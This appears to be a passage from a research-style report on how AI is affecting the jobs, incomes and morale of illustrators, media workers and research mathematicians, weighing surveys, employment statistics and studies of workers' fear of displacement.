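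Job losses in graphic design and broadcasting are easier to attribute to AI than those in newspapers, because employment in both fields had been fairly stable until around the time the technology arrived, while newspapers were already declining. Politano's figures are strong evidence that paid employment in the American media is shrinking, but because they are only industry totals, they are weak evidence about why.

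### Why the sources disagree

These studies count different people and stop at different dates.

| Source | Covers the self-employed? | Last data | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makridis, employer statistics | No | 2024 | Pay in salaried artistic jobs |
| Makridis, census survey | Yes, if art is their main job | 2024 | Average earnings and hours of working artists |
| Illustrators' survey | Yes | 2026 | The kinds of harm illustrators meet, and probably that they are spreading |
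| Photographers' survey | Yes | January 2026 | That some members attribute lost commissions to AI |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes | January 2026 | How artists who oppose AI experience it at work |
| Politano | No | Summer 2026 | The total number of media jobs |

The average income of working artists can rise because lower earners leave the profession. Suppose four illustrators earn $50,000 each and six earn $20,000 each, an average of $32,000. AI then cuts everyone's income by a tenth, and three of the lower earners move into shop work. The remaining seven earn $234,000 in total, an average of about $33,400. The average has risen by 4 percent, although every illustrator has lost income and the group's total has fallen by 27 percent. The census survey samples different people each year and classifies workers by their main job, so it would record the three who left as shop workers.

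The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) summarises a survey of 1,500 illustrators worldwide by Hireillo, a directory where clients find illustrators. Median earnings rose among full-time illustrators in the United States and Britain and fell among part-timers. This could mean that established illustrators are doing well while less established ones are doing badly. It could also mean that struggling full-timers became part-timers, which would raise the full-time median.

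The exposure score only partly counts tasks that need an image generator, and official statistics put illustrators in the same occupation as painters and sculptors, whose work is largely physical. Illustrators may therefore be counted among the less exposed artists in Makridis's comparison, although image generators threaten them more than most. Suppose that composers and animators earn 1 percent more while AI cuts the earnings of the group that includes illustrators by 1 percent. The comparison would then show a 2-point benefit from exposure to AI, half of it due to the loss in the illustrators' group.

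The surveys also sampled different kinds of artists. A quarter of the artists in Gallup's panel use AI frequently, while 85 percent of the respondents to Jiang and colleagues' survey never use it. This is partly because Gallup's panel includes producers and musicians, while the other survey covers only visual artists. Even so, the two samples probably do not represent the same profession. Gallup's artists did not join the panel to talk about AI, so its results are probably closer to how artists actually use the technology. The smaller survey is more informative about artists who refuse to use it.

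The sources disagree partly because they cover different dates. Image generators improved greatly after 2024, and the illustrators' survey found much more lost work in 2026 than in 2025. But if media jobs disappeared at the steady rate of about 50,000 a year that Politano describes, more than half of the losses had already happened by the end of 2024, when Makridis's data stop. His comparison of more and less exposed artists would have missed most of those losses whatever dates it covered. If a studio moves its filming abroad, for example, camera operators lose jobs and industry employment falls, but the gap between the two groups widens only if the losses fall more heavily on the more exposed artists.

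## Mathematicians after the AI proofs of 2026

There is even less employment evidence on research mathematicians than on artists, because AI took over much of mathematicians' central task, proving theorems, within a single year. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten problems they had recently solved in their research but withheld the solutions. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, reports that the two commercial systems the mathematicians tried did poorly, while a Google DeepMind system solved six of the ten.

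AI soon solved much harder problems. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. In September, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) counts 13 famous problems solved in 2026, all with AI, compared with about three a year from 2015 to 2025.

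On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the work took about six weeks. A month before the announcement, Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had guessed that humans and AI would prove it together in about 2050.

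The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. Nobody has read it all, and Alpöge estimates that a readable version would be more than 250,000 pages long. Many mathematicians hope that the need to understand such proofs will give them work in the future.

### How mathematicians responded

In early October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist who cried that week: "They have annihilated my field of research." Steven Strogatz of Cornell University told Thompson that he feels exhilarated on some days, but that "there is enormous grief". Strogatz sees mathematics as a conversation across generations, in which Archimedes left theorems for later people to find, and he feels that machines have interrupted it.

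Kevin Buzzard, a British number theorist, was leading a project to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when Anthropic finished one first. In his blog post *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (Xena, 2026), he nevertheless writes, "I wake up every morning feeling excited about the future of my field." He also describes colleagues who don't feel this way, including a postdoc (a researcher on a temporary contract after the doctorate) who was thinking of leaving research.

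Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expect the profession to change rather than disappear. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), they argue that it will move away from an "ownership culture", in which credit goes to whoever proves a theorem first, and towards understanding, judgement and communication. Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at a July congress for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* and found many of them optimistic, though that was before the autumn's results.

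Duminil-Copin and Strogatz have secure positions, so they are unlikely to be grieving over a lost salary. Younger mathematicians have more at stake. A questionnaire that three MIT graduate students wrote for their own department spread to nearly 60 universities and drew 268 replies from doctoral students and postdocs. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports that about 70 percent thought they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics since the summer, and 9 percent more likely. Seventy-six percent expected AI to make a permanent post harder to get.

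As in the illustrators' survey, respondents chose to take part. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* notes that the students themselves do not present the sample as representative. It also reports that 81 percent of respondents had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8 percent had decided to. The replies came in before the Riemann proof, so the mood may now be worse.

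Some mathematicians consider the discussion of mood a distraction. Guillen (2026), in *It is time for a New Deal for mathematics*, complains that his colleagues have hardly discussed their material interests, despite discussing their feelings at length.

### No fall that anyone can tie to AI

No published figures show a fall in mathematicians' employment that anyone can tie to AI. The main official source on young mathematicians is an annual survey of new US doctorate recipients by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). The table uses 2023 figures from NCSES's *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex*, recalculated as shares of everyone who reported their plans.

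| Plans on graduating, 2023 | All mathematics and statistics | Mathematics alone |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorates reporting plans | 1,881 | 782 |
| Postdoc arranged | 33% | 44% |
| Job arranged in business | 27% | 12% |
| Academic job arranged, other than a postdoc | 13% | 15% |
| Still looking for work or study | 20% | 24% |

In mathematics alone, about 43 people went straight into a tenure-track post, which can become permanent. Numbers this small vary a lot from year to year. Among new mathematicians who took academic jobs, the tenure-track share rose from 17 percent in NCSES's 2022 figures to 36 percent a year later, for reasons unrelated to AI proofs. The 2024 edition covers doctorates awarded up to June 2024, two years before this summer's events.

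The American Mathematical Society (AMS) has also surveyed new doctorates and departments' hiring, and its reports show that mathematicians were leaving universities long before the AI proofs of 2026. AMS's *2015 Annual Survey of the Mathematical Sciences in the US* (2016) found that 35 percent of new doctorates hired in the United States had gone to non-academic employers, a five-year high, and that 6.5 percent of new doctorates in the country were unemployed. In the same year's hiring survey, 52 percent of the posts departments were trying to fill were not on the tenure track.

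Job advertisements would react sooner than head counts, but the academic market was already weak in subjects other than mathematics. In *Job market update, fall 2026*, Deal (2026) counted professor-track posts in linguistics advertised between 1 July and 15 November and found the third-worst start to an academic year on record, slightly better than 2025. In history, tenure-line advertisements fell last year to their lowest number since the pandemic, according to the American Historical Association (AHA). The American Economic Association's survey (AEA, 2025) found that economics departments planned to hire an average of about one assistant professor for every two departments in the 2025–26 season.

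Much of this weakness comes from cuts in public money. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur's *Before the Exodus?* (2026) reports that the US government terminated or froze nearly $3 billion of grants from its health and science agencies in early 2025, affecting about 3,800 projects. The government then proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in mathematics, by 55 percent. Universities have shrunk many graduate programmes in response, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. Guillen argues that the post-war bargain between government, universities and industry had broken down well before the cuts and the AI proofs.

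Azoulay and colleagues also show how much a funding shock alone can change young scientists' plans. Of 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedicine, barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months before. Funding cuts could explain mathematicians' doubts too, but AI is the more likely cause of the change the MIT students recorded, because they asked about changes over the past few months, when the cuts were more than a year old.

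Separating the two causes in hiring data will require comparing mathematics with other subjects. If advertisements for mathematics posts fell by 30 percent next year, and those in subjects with similar funding and student numbers fell by 20 percent, AI proofs could account for about 10 percentage points of the fall. A suitable comparison will be hard to find. History depends less on federal grants than mathematics does, so a new cut to those grants would reduce mathematics hiring more, which would look like an effect of AI. Statistics and theoretical physics are closer to mathematics in their funding, but AI is changing them too.

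### An occupation too small for the usual surveys

The Current Population Survey covers about 60,000 of some 130 million US households, or roughly one in 2,200. The US has just under 60,000 college mathematics teachers and titled mathematicians, so a typical month's sample should contain about 27 of them. If a tenth lost their jobs, that count would fall by about three, which is less than the five or so by which it typically varies by chance.

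Mathematicians are also hard to see in official statistics because statisticians pool small groups. The 2,400 people with the title of mathematician are counted among "computer and mathematical occupations", a category that includes 1.7 million software developers. If every mathematician in the category lost their job, its employment would fall by less than 0.2 percent. The category excludes college mathematics teachers, who are classified with other teachers. Any finding about "computer and mathematical" workers, including an exposure score, is therefore in effect about programmers.

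The Korea Times (2025) reports a 37.7 percent unemployment rate in South Korea for new doctorate holders in natural sciences, mathematics and statistics combined. The figure predates the AI proofs and does not separate mathematicians from other scientists.

Surveys designed for scientists do somewhat better, but their samples are also too small for some occupations. In NCSES's *Unemployment rate among U.S. residing doctoral scientists and engineers, by occupation*, the 2023 rate for biochemists and biophysicists is 2.2 percent with a standard error of 0.75 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.7 to 3.7 percent. For some other small occupations, the agency withholds the rate. Non-response makes the problem worse. The AMS reports that departments told it of 1,960 new doctorates for 2017–18, but only 390 of the graduates answered its questions about employment.

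Even a perfect survey could not yet detect an effect on appointments, because mathematics departments hire once a year, during the academic year before the posts begin in autumn. A department that advertised in autumn 2026 probably had its budget approved that spring or summer, before most of the AI results. Any effect on appointments could therefore appear in autumn 2027 at the earliest. Departments that plan their budgets with the Riemann proof in mind will be filling posts that begin in 2028.

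Head counts will change even later, because tenured professors keep their jobs. In academic history, job advertisements collected by the American Historical Association fell by almost 40 percent in the years after the 2008 recession and never recovered, but the number of full-time historians in its directory of departments fell by only 13 percent between 2010 and 2025. If AI did begin to close off academic careers in mathematics this year, the employment totals might look normal until the 2030s.

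### What universities pay for

Avigad, who directs an NSF-funded institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, says academic mathematicians have jobs because some students choose to major in mathematics and far more have to take it for degrees in engineering, business or computer science. Etingof and Gerovitch add that donors have endowed a noticeable share of posts specifically for mathematics, and universities generally can't spend that money on anything else. Mathematicians also receive research grants. The NSF's main call for mathematics projects is worth $200 million, or about $3,500 for each college mathematics teacher in the United States.

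A university also employs researchers for their reputation, which helps attract students, staff and donations. So when an AI proves a theorem, the professor still has lectures to give and keeps the post. In the task model, the AI has taken over one of the professor's tasks, and the university pays most of the salary for the others. An illustrator whose client switches to an image generator has no such protection, because the client was paying only for the picture.

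Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician, argues that the protection would last even if AI became better than people at every part of mathematics, including teaching. *The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026) presents his argument as a dialogue. He assumes that people capable of deep thought have richer lives and that abstract mathematics is one of the best ways to develop that ability. He also expects most people who want to learn deep mathematics to want to learn it from other people, citing the unpopularity of online schooling during the pandemic and the failure of mass online courses. If all this is true, some students will continue paying to study with human experts, and universities that keep their mathematicians will do better than those that don't. He thinks this holds even if all outside funding for research disappears.

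Thomas Koberda, the other speaker, doubts several of the steps. He suggests that a machine might one day be better company than a human teacher, and that if AI has already worked everything out, people might find more pleasant ways to train their minds. He worries most about a break in the training of mathematicians, which could happen if, for example, many universities cut mathematics at the same time. People might then never recover the culture of doing it. He notes that the University of Chicago considered replacing much of its foreign-language teaching with ChatGPT, though it seems not to have done so.

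Kontorovich's argument makes it plausible that some human mathematicians will keep their jobs, but it can't show how many. It also concerns students who want to learn deep mathematics, while much of the teaching is for students who take calculus because their degree requires it. Avigad worries more about these courses. Students can already do the traditional homework with AI, and if mathematicians don't teach engineers to solve problems with it, engineering departments may stop sending their students. Suppose 30 of a mathematics department's 40 teaching posts serve other departments. If those departments cut their required mathematics by a quarter, the university could drop seven or eight posts without closing anything or deciding that research no longer mattered.

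That has not happened yet. Etingof and Gerovitch point out that excellent free lectures and textbooks have been online for years without displacing university teaching. This is decent evidence that universities change slowly, but weaker evidence about AI, because a recorded lecture cannot answer a student's questions.

### How posts could still go

Proving theorems, the part of the job that AI has taken over, may bring in little money, but it has largely decided who gets hired. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes an unwritten rule among mathematicians that the best jobs go to those who prove the hardest theorems, while explaining other people's work counts against a candidate. *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* (Howlett, 2026), written in the summer, says that a few months earlier any one of the new AI results would have been enough to win a young mathematician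 a tenure-track job.

A candidate can now lose the results she was counting on. DeepTech reports two cases from the MIT students' survey. One mathematician's collaborators had several papers in progress that lost their publication value after this year's AI announcements. Another group shared a problem with a visitor after agreeing with him to work on it without AI, and within days he sent them a complete AI-generated proof. Avigad describes a similar shock to a team of mostly early-career researchers who had spent almost two years on a computer-checked proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions. The company Math Inc. finished the proof with its own AI system, though it later agreed to give the team credit.

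None of this reduces the number of posts, because a department with one vacancy will still appoint one person. If one candidate loses the post, another gets it. But losing it harms people who have short contracts and no time to build another record. Etingof and Gerovitch propose that departments rely more on talks, discussion, oral examination and collaborative work, and less on papers alone. That would be fairer to such candidates, although it takes more time and probably leaves more room for favouritism.

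Changes in grant spending could cut jobs more directly, because grants pay for many of the temporary posts. One respondent to the MIT survey, quoted by DeepTech, asked whether a university would rather spend $40,000 a year on a postdoc or $2,000 on AI use for a professor. If a funder that supports 100 such postdocs moved a tenth of the money to computing, it could give 200 professors $2,000 each, and ten postdocs would lose their jobs. The comparison leaves out the teaching that many postdocs do, but it is still the most concrete account of how AI could replace mathematicians. Jobs could be lost this way without any university closing a department.

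Senior mathematicians have suggested that people could make a living by "digesting" AI proofs, turning them into ideas that others can follow. There are 17 million lines of Lean to interpret, but the work would need funding. In October, the Simons Foundation, together with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced a $15 million programme that includes funding for workshops and for checking AI-assisted results. A commenter on Tao's blog estimated that $15 million would fund only a few dozen two-year postdocs. More than half of the respondents to the MIT survey said they would leave mathematics if digesting AI proofs were the only work left.

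If many of them did leave, mathematics would shrink even if no employer cut a post. Graduate students teach classes and assist with research, so a department that can't recruit them has to pay others to teach or offer fewer classes. The remaining candidates would face less competition for jobs. Since funding cuts were already shrinking graduate programmes, a smaller intake in 2027 could mean that universities offered fewer places or that fewer people wanted them. Telling the two apart would require figures on applications as well as admissions.

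The most immediate danger may be to mathematicians' jobs outside universities. More than a quarter of people who earned doctorates in mathematics and statistics in 2023 had a job lined up in business, twice as many as had an academic post other than a postdoc. Among those with any definite job, 60.9 percent were going into business in 2022 and 60.8 percent in 2023. The number of jobs could still have fallen while the share held steady, and both figures predate the era of AI agents. Etingof and Gerovitch note that mathematicians who leave academia have historically done very well. But many go into technology and finance, where firms hire them for programming and data analysis, and the evidence of reduced hiring is strongest for beginning programmers.

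A doctorate may still help. Raymond and Dillon found that firms using GitHub's Copilot chose engineers with more advanced degrees, but they also chose people with more experience, which a new graduate lacks. AI companies are hiring some mathematicians, including Ken Ono, who left his university for a start-up called Axiom Math. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that he told an audience in Berkeley they might graduate into "a profession that might not even exist". Start-ups like his can employ only a few of the nearly 2,000 people who earn US doctorates in mathematics and statistics each year. If ordinary technology firms hire fewer of the rest, more of them will compete for academic posts, and university jobs could become harder to get even if universities advertise as many as before.

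## Whether the distress follows lost jobs or expected ones

Some tenured mathematicians are grieving over AI even though they have lost no salary to it. Illustrators who have lost half their income are also distressed. Distress over AI can have at least four sources. A person may have lost income because AI now does work she used to sell. She may be unable to enter the profession because employers have stopped hiring beginners. She may expect a loss that has not happened. Or she may keep her job and pay but lose what made the work worthwhile, or the standing that came with being good at it.

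Each source would leave different traces.

| Source of distress | Who should feel it most | What should relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income | People whose earnings have fallen | Other work, or money |
| Blocked entry | Graduates and people on short contracts | More openings for beginners |
| Expected loss | People who believe AI will take their work, even if their earnings are steady | Good evidence that the work is safe |
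| Lost meaning or standing | People who most valued the tasks AI took over, even in secure posts | A change in the work itself, since money would do little |

Surveys that question people only once can rarely show whether distress comes from losing work or from expecting to lose it, because each can lead to the other. An illustrator who lost a client in March has good reason to expect to lose another by June. Studies that follow the same people for years are better at separating the two. If someone's mood worsens before her income falls, expectation is the likelier cause. An experiment would separate them better still, by giving a randomly chosen half of a group new information about their job prospects without changing anyone's income.

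### Japanese artists

In October 2025 the Freelance League of Japan collected 24,991 replies to an online survey of creative workers. Amber V's *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI “a serious threat” to their livelihood* reports that 54 percent were illustrators and 15 percent were manga artists. Of all respondents, 88.6 percent agreed that generative AI is a serious threat to their livelihood, most of them strongly, while about 12 percent said it had reduced their income. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that 9.3 percent had lost between a tenth and a half of their income over the past year, and 2.7 percent had lost more than half.

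Even if every artist who reported losing income also felt threatened, about 86 percent of those who felt threatened had reported no lost income, so for most of them the threat was of future losses.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The two bands of losses add up to 12 percent, so that figure seems to leave out artists who lost less than a tenth of their income. It may also miss artists who lost a client to AI but replaced the work. The survey was open to anyone, so worried artists probably replied more often. But even if artists who felt threatened were five times as likely to reply as the rest, the true share who felt threatened would still be about 61 percent.

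The gap between actual and expected losses narrows considerably when the questions are worded more specifically. Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports on a spring 2026 survey of about 300 Japanese creators by the newspaper Nikkei and a freelancers' association. Twenty-two percent said generative AI had lowered their income in the past year, 9 percent said it had raised it, and 49 percent expected their income to fall further within three years. Expected losses were about twice as common as actual ones, compared with seven times in the larger survey. The rise from 12 to 22 percent may be partly real, but the two polls reached different people and this one was very small.

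In May 2023, less than a year after image generators reached the public, 58.5 percent of nearly 27,000 creators in an industry survey were concerned about losing their jobs (The Japan Times, 2023). A few had already lost contracts, one because a client said that AI could make pictures instantly. By October 2025, 93.3 percent were concerned about losing current or future work, though that wording is broader than the earlier one.

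Japanese workers in general are calmer than the country's artists, so the artists aren't simply sharing a national mood. The OECD finds no clear evidence that AI is cutting jobs in Japan, and many workers there, especially in high-skilled occupations, think AI is more likely to create jobs than to destroy them over the next ten years. British creative workers resemble Japan's artists. Queen Mary University of London's *Key Findings* reports that they were more pessimistic about the effects they predicted from AI than about those they had experienced.

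### How many workers are afraid

American workers are less frightened than Japanese artists, but their fear is rising. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) and Fortune (2026) report separate Gallup polls. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center poll. For *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Bracha, Hagler and Tang (2026) added questions about AI to the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations, a panel of about 1,300 household heads. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had the polling company YouGov ask 1,250 employed adults whether they had already lost a job to AI, and describes the answers in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026).

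| What people said | Share | Earlier share |
|---|---|---|
| Technology could make my job obsolete (Gallup, September 2026) | 27% | 20% a year before |
| My job is very or somewhat likely to go within five years (Gallup, early 2026) | 18% | 15% in 2025 |
| I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI (Bracha and colleagues, December 2025) | 10% | 5% a year before |
| AI will bring layoffs or fewer jobs in my industry (Bracha and colleagues, December 2025) | 60% | |
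| I am very concerned that people who want work can't find it (Pew, October 2026) | 48% | 27% in July 2022 |
| I have lost a job to AI since 2023 (Dixon, August 2026) | 3% | |

People are much more pessimistic about jobs in their industry than about their own. Someone who expects layoffs in her industry but doesn't expect to be laid off herself may still be distressed, and a survey that covers only her own job would miss it.

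Dixon's 3 percent is smaller than the other figures but probably still too high. It would mean that nearly 5 million of the roughly 160 million Americans in work had lost a job to AI, and YouGov left out anyone who lost a job and has not found another. The official count of workers displaced for any reason was 7.4 million over the three years to December 2025, so AI would have to account for more than half of recent displacement. No payroll study comes close to supporting that. Some of the roughly 38 people behind the figure probably blamed AI for a loss that had another cause, or counted a lost contract as a lost job. Dixon himself says that workers can hardly know for certain.

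Pew's figure has risen steadily, and Brown and Rothschild suggest that fear of AI may be eroding confidence in the job market. The largest increase between surveys, from 31 to 40 percent, came during 2024, well before agents could do a day's programming unaided. Weak hiring could explain the loss of confidence equally well. Unemployment claims have been historically low this autumn, but in September Americans estimated their chance of finding a new job within three months of a layoff at 46 percent.

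Workers are perhaps a little too pessimistic, but they are right that finding work has become harder. The San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* (2026) found that the share of unemployed people who find work in a month fell from 30 percent in January 2023 to 25 percent three years later. At a constant 25 percent a month, about 58 percent would find work within three months, down from about 66 percent at the old rate. The real figure is lower, because the long-term unemployed find jobs more slowly.

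On the whole, US workers are not more afraid of losing their jobs soon. YCharts' *US Job Separation Expectations*, which republishes the New York Fed's series, shows that in April 2026 the average worker saw a 14.6 percent chance of losing her job within a year, against a long-run average of 14.2 percent. Fear of losing a job to AI doubled over 2025 without raising this number. People may expect the loss to be more than a year away, or worry about AI may have replaced older worries, such as a recession or a plant closure.

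### Following the same workers

The best evidence that expecting to lose a job is associated with distress, even without losing it, comes from a panel of US workers that Gallup surveyed in four waves between 2023 and early 2026. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis compares each worker's answers when they thought technology was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job with their answers when they did not.

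| Outcome | Difference when the worker expected to lose the job |
|---|---|
| Engagement at work | 0.20 standard deviations lower |
| Job satisfaction | 0.19 standard deviations lower |
| Burnout | 0.18 standard deviations higher |
| Actively looking for another job | 4.1 percentage points more likely |

These effects are modest. A rise of 0.18 standard deviations takes someone with average burnout to about the 57th percentile. All of these people still had jobs, so unemployment does not explain the differences. Neither does temperament, since each worker is compared with herself. But the method can't exclude other changes that happen at the same time as the fear. For example, a company that loses its biggest customer may frighten its staff and overwork them in the same month. Burnout could also come first and make the future look worse.

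Makridis found that workers who feel respected, or feel that their employer cares about them, are six to seven percentage points less likely to fear losing their job to AI. Gallup sells management advice, so it has an interest in that result. The finding is still plausible, and it suggests that fear depends on more than how much of the job AI can do.

AI use itself seems to raise fear. In most waves, workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to think their job was very likely to disappear. Bracha and colleagues found a more complicated pattern among workers with some exposure to AI. About 6 percent of those who felt strongly that AI had made them more productive worried about losing their job to it, as did about 6 percent of those who felt strongly that it had not. Among neutral workers, who had typically handed some tasks to AI without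 getting much more done, 21 percent were worried. Both findings could hold if frequent use frightens people mainly when it does little to raise their productivity.

Psychologists and sociologists have long studied the fear of losing a job one still has, which they call job insecurity. Makridis notes that decades of this research, across industries and countries, have linked it to lower satisfaction, lower commitment and a stronger wish to leave, and that his estimates are of similar size. Most older estimates compare different workers, so they are open to the objection about temperament that his design answers.

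This research also compares the health effects of job insecurity and unemployment, which can't be done with Gallup's data because everyone in its panel was employed. But the total harm also depends on how many people are affected. If 18 percent of workers fear for their jobs and 3 percent have lost one, fear does as much harm overall if it is a sixth as bad for each person. So even if unemployment is several times worse for the individual, most of the distress over AI could be among people who still have jobs.

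### The German panel and the missing experiment

German data cover a longer period and are more reassuring. *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2025) uses a survey that followed German workers from 2000 to 2020. It scores occupations for exposure to AI and uses difference-in-differences to compare exposed workers with others. The earlier working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Workers’ Well-being* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2023), assigns each person the exposure of the first occupation they had held, so that workers who change jobs to avoid AI, or to use it, stay in the same group. Wellbeing and economic worries had moved in parallel in the two groups before AI became widely available.

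The working paper found that exposed workers had become less satisfied with their lives and jobs since 2015 and more worried about job security, with no significant effect on their mental health. The published article, according to Workplace Insight's *Workplace AI doesn’t appear to be having a negative effect on wellbeing*, found no clear evidence of harm to mental health or job satisfaction, and physical health may have improved slightly, particularly among workers without a college degree. Because the findings changed this much between versions, they probably depend on choices about measurement, and neither version should carry much weight alone.

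The study also concerns a different technology. Its data end in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, and few German office workers could by 2020 have seen a machine do the central part of their job. The study is a fair reason to doubt that AI in a workplace must make people miserable, but it can't be used to predict how a programmer will feel in 2026.

Both panels leave open whether belief causes the distress, but an experiment could test this. Lehner, Talesara and Wickard ran a similar experiment in Austria, though not about AI. In *Worker Beliefs about Layoff Risk* (2025), they told unemployed workers how often particular firms had laid people off. Workers preferred safer firms but often misjudged which firms were safer, so the information could correct their beliefs.

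An AI version would tell a random half of a group of software developers how exposed their occupation is to AI, then ask the whole group about worry, job search and plans to retrain. Any difference between the halves would come from the belief alone. But exposure scores depend heavily on which model does the rating, so the researchers could alarm people with one score and reassure them with another. It would be more honest to show people recent hiring figures for their own occupation and age group.

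### What fits each profession

For software engineers, the strongest evidence is for blocked entry, and it comes from the payroll records of young developers. The surveys that measure fear include few of the people who have been shut out. Gallup and YouGov questioned people with jobs, and the New York Fed's panel consists of household heads, so none of them would include a graduate who lives with her parents while applying for work.

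Employed developers are more likely to be expecting to lose their jobs. Makridis found more fear in occupations with higher exposure scores, and the gap began to widen in early 2026. Developers have also seen some recent layoffs. Fox Business' *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* reports that technology workers were already more exposed to layoffs than workers in other industries, although American employees generally do not attribute cuts at their companies to AI.

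Some of the strain comes from current working conditions, too. In Bracha and colleagues' survey, 19 percent of workers who were neutral about AI's effect on their productivity had faced new and unmanageable expectations at work, compared with 2 percent of those who felt strongly that it had not helped. Many software engineers could be in the neutral group, since Chen and Stratton found that AI agents produced much more code but hardly any more finished work. A developer whose manager expects twice the output, and who spends her day reviewing AI-written code, can be unhappy without having lost her job or any income.

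All four sources of distress are present among artists. Nearly half of the British illustrators who answered their association's survey had lost work to AI, so as a group they have far more reason for distress than most American workers. Artists' distress doesn't seem to be only about money. When the Freelance League of Japan asked creators about schemes for sharing AI companies' revenue, a third could not agree with any option, which was the most common answer. More than a quarter thought that training AI on their work should be prohibited in principle. Some may distrust the schemes, but people who objected only to lost income would probably show more interest in payment.

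Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, interviewed 20 visual artists, writers and programmers about consent, credit and compensation for the use of their work in training AI. They cite earlier research in which creators accepted less pay to have their names on their work. An illustrator can therefore feel denied credit by an image generator even if she has lost no clients to it. This grievance is probably stronger among artists than programmers, because an artist's style is recognisably hers, while users of most commercial code don't know who wrote it.

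General exhaustion among creative workers is harder to attribute to AI. May (2026) reports in *The state of the creative industry 2026* that 69 percent of 882 respondents to Creative Boom's survey had experienced burnout in the past year. Eighty-six percent used AI, and only 10 percent thought its overall effect on their industry was positive. Burnout was most common among mid-career people, at 77 percent, and least common among founders and studio leaders, at 59 percent. May guesses that founders have more control over their workload, but that would have been true without AI, and the survey has no earlier figure for comparison.

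Mathematicians come closest to a clear case of distress over lost meaning rather than lost jobs, since no data yet tie job losses among them to AI. The strongest evidence is that most respondents to the MIT students' questionnaire said they would leave if the only work left were digesting AI proofs. In that scenario they would still have jobs but would no longer prove things themselves. People often say they would quit and then don't, but mathematicians worried only about pay would not answer this way. Most of these young mathematicians also expect job losses.

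Other highly educated Americans may have begun to feel the same. In Bracha and colleagues' survey, no respondent with a doctorate was worried about losing a job to AI in December 2024, but 14 percent were a year later. A panel of 1,300 can include only a few dozen people with doctorates, so the rise may reflect just five or six answers. Worry about meaning also extends beyond people with unusual vocations. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026) reports that American adults fear AI will take much of the meaning out of work in general.

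### Whether the fear is mistaken

Fear of job losses that haven't happened may still be reasonable, because recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and a group of practised forecasters underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected AI to reach 32 percent on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September. People who worried in 2024 that AI would soon do their work were more likely to be right about the technology than people who dismissed the worry.

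She may still have been wrong about her job. Todd forecasts what AI can do and what its makers earn, and employment has not followed either very closely. The New York Fed's *AI Adoption and Employment Expectations* (2026) reports that pay and headcount across the economy have changed little while AI spread fast, although hiring has declined for people at the start of their careers and in occupations exposed to AI. Even in computing occupations, people were using AI for only a fraction of the tasks it could do.

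By a rough calculation, AI would have to more than double the present rate of job displacement for workers' expectations to come true. If the 18 percent of workers who think their job is very or somewhat likely to disappear within five years put the chance at 50 percent on average, their expectations imply the loss of about 9 percent of jobs in that time, or 1.8 percent a year. The official count of displaced workers, for all causes, is about 1.5 percent of employed people a year. Such an increase is possible, but the employment data show no sign of it yet.

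Individual professions can be well ahead of the average. In the 2023 survey of Japanese creators, 58.5 percent were concerned about losing their jobs. Two and a half years later, 12 percent of a similar group had lost at least a tenth of their income to AI, and in the smaller Nikkei poll the following spring, 22 percent had lost some income. So most of those who were afraid in 2023 have kept their incomes so far, though a sizeable minority have not. This doesn't refute their fear, which had no date attached. The fear was also reasonable, because a one-in-five chance of losing income is worth worrying about even though the most likely outcome is no loss.

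### What the fear costs

Fear of losing a job to AI can do harm even if it is mistaken, because many people change their behavior in response. Besides the burnout and job searches in Gallup's panel, the Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) reports that this fear affected what households expected to save in the coming year, with more workers expecting to save less. This is surprising because economists usually expect frightened people to save more. The bank's researchers suggest that high living costs may be compounding the worry, in which case some of the people most afraid of losing their income are also the least prepared for it.

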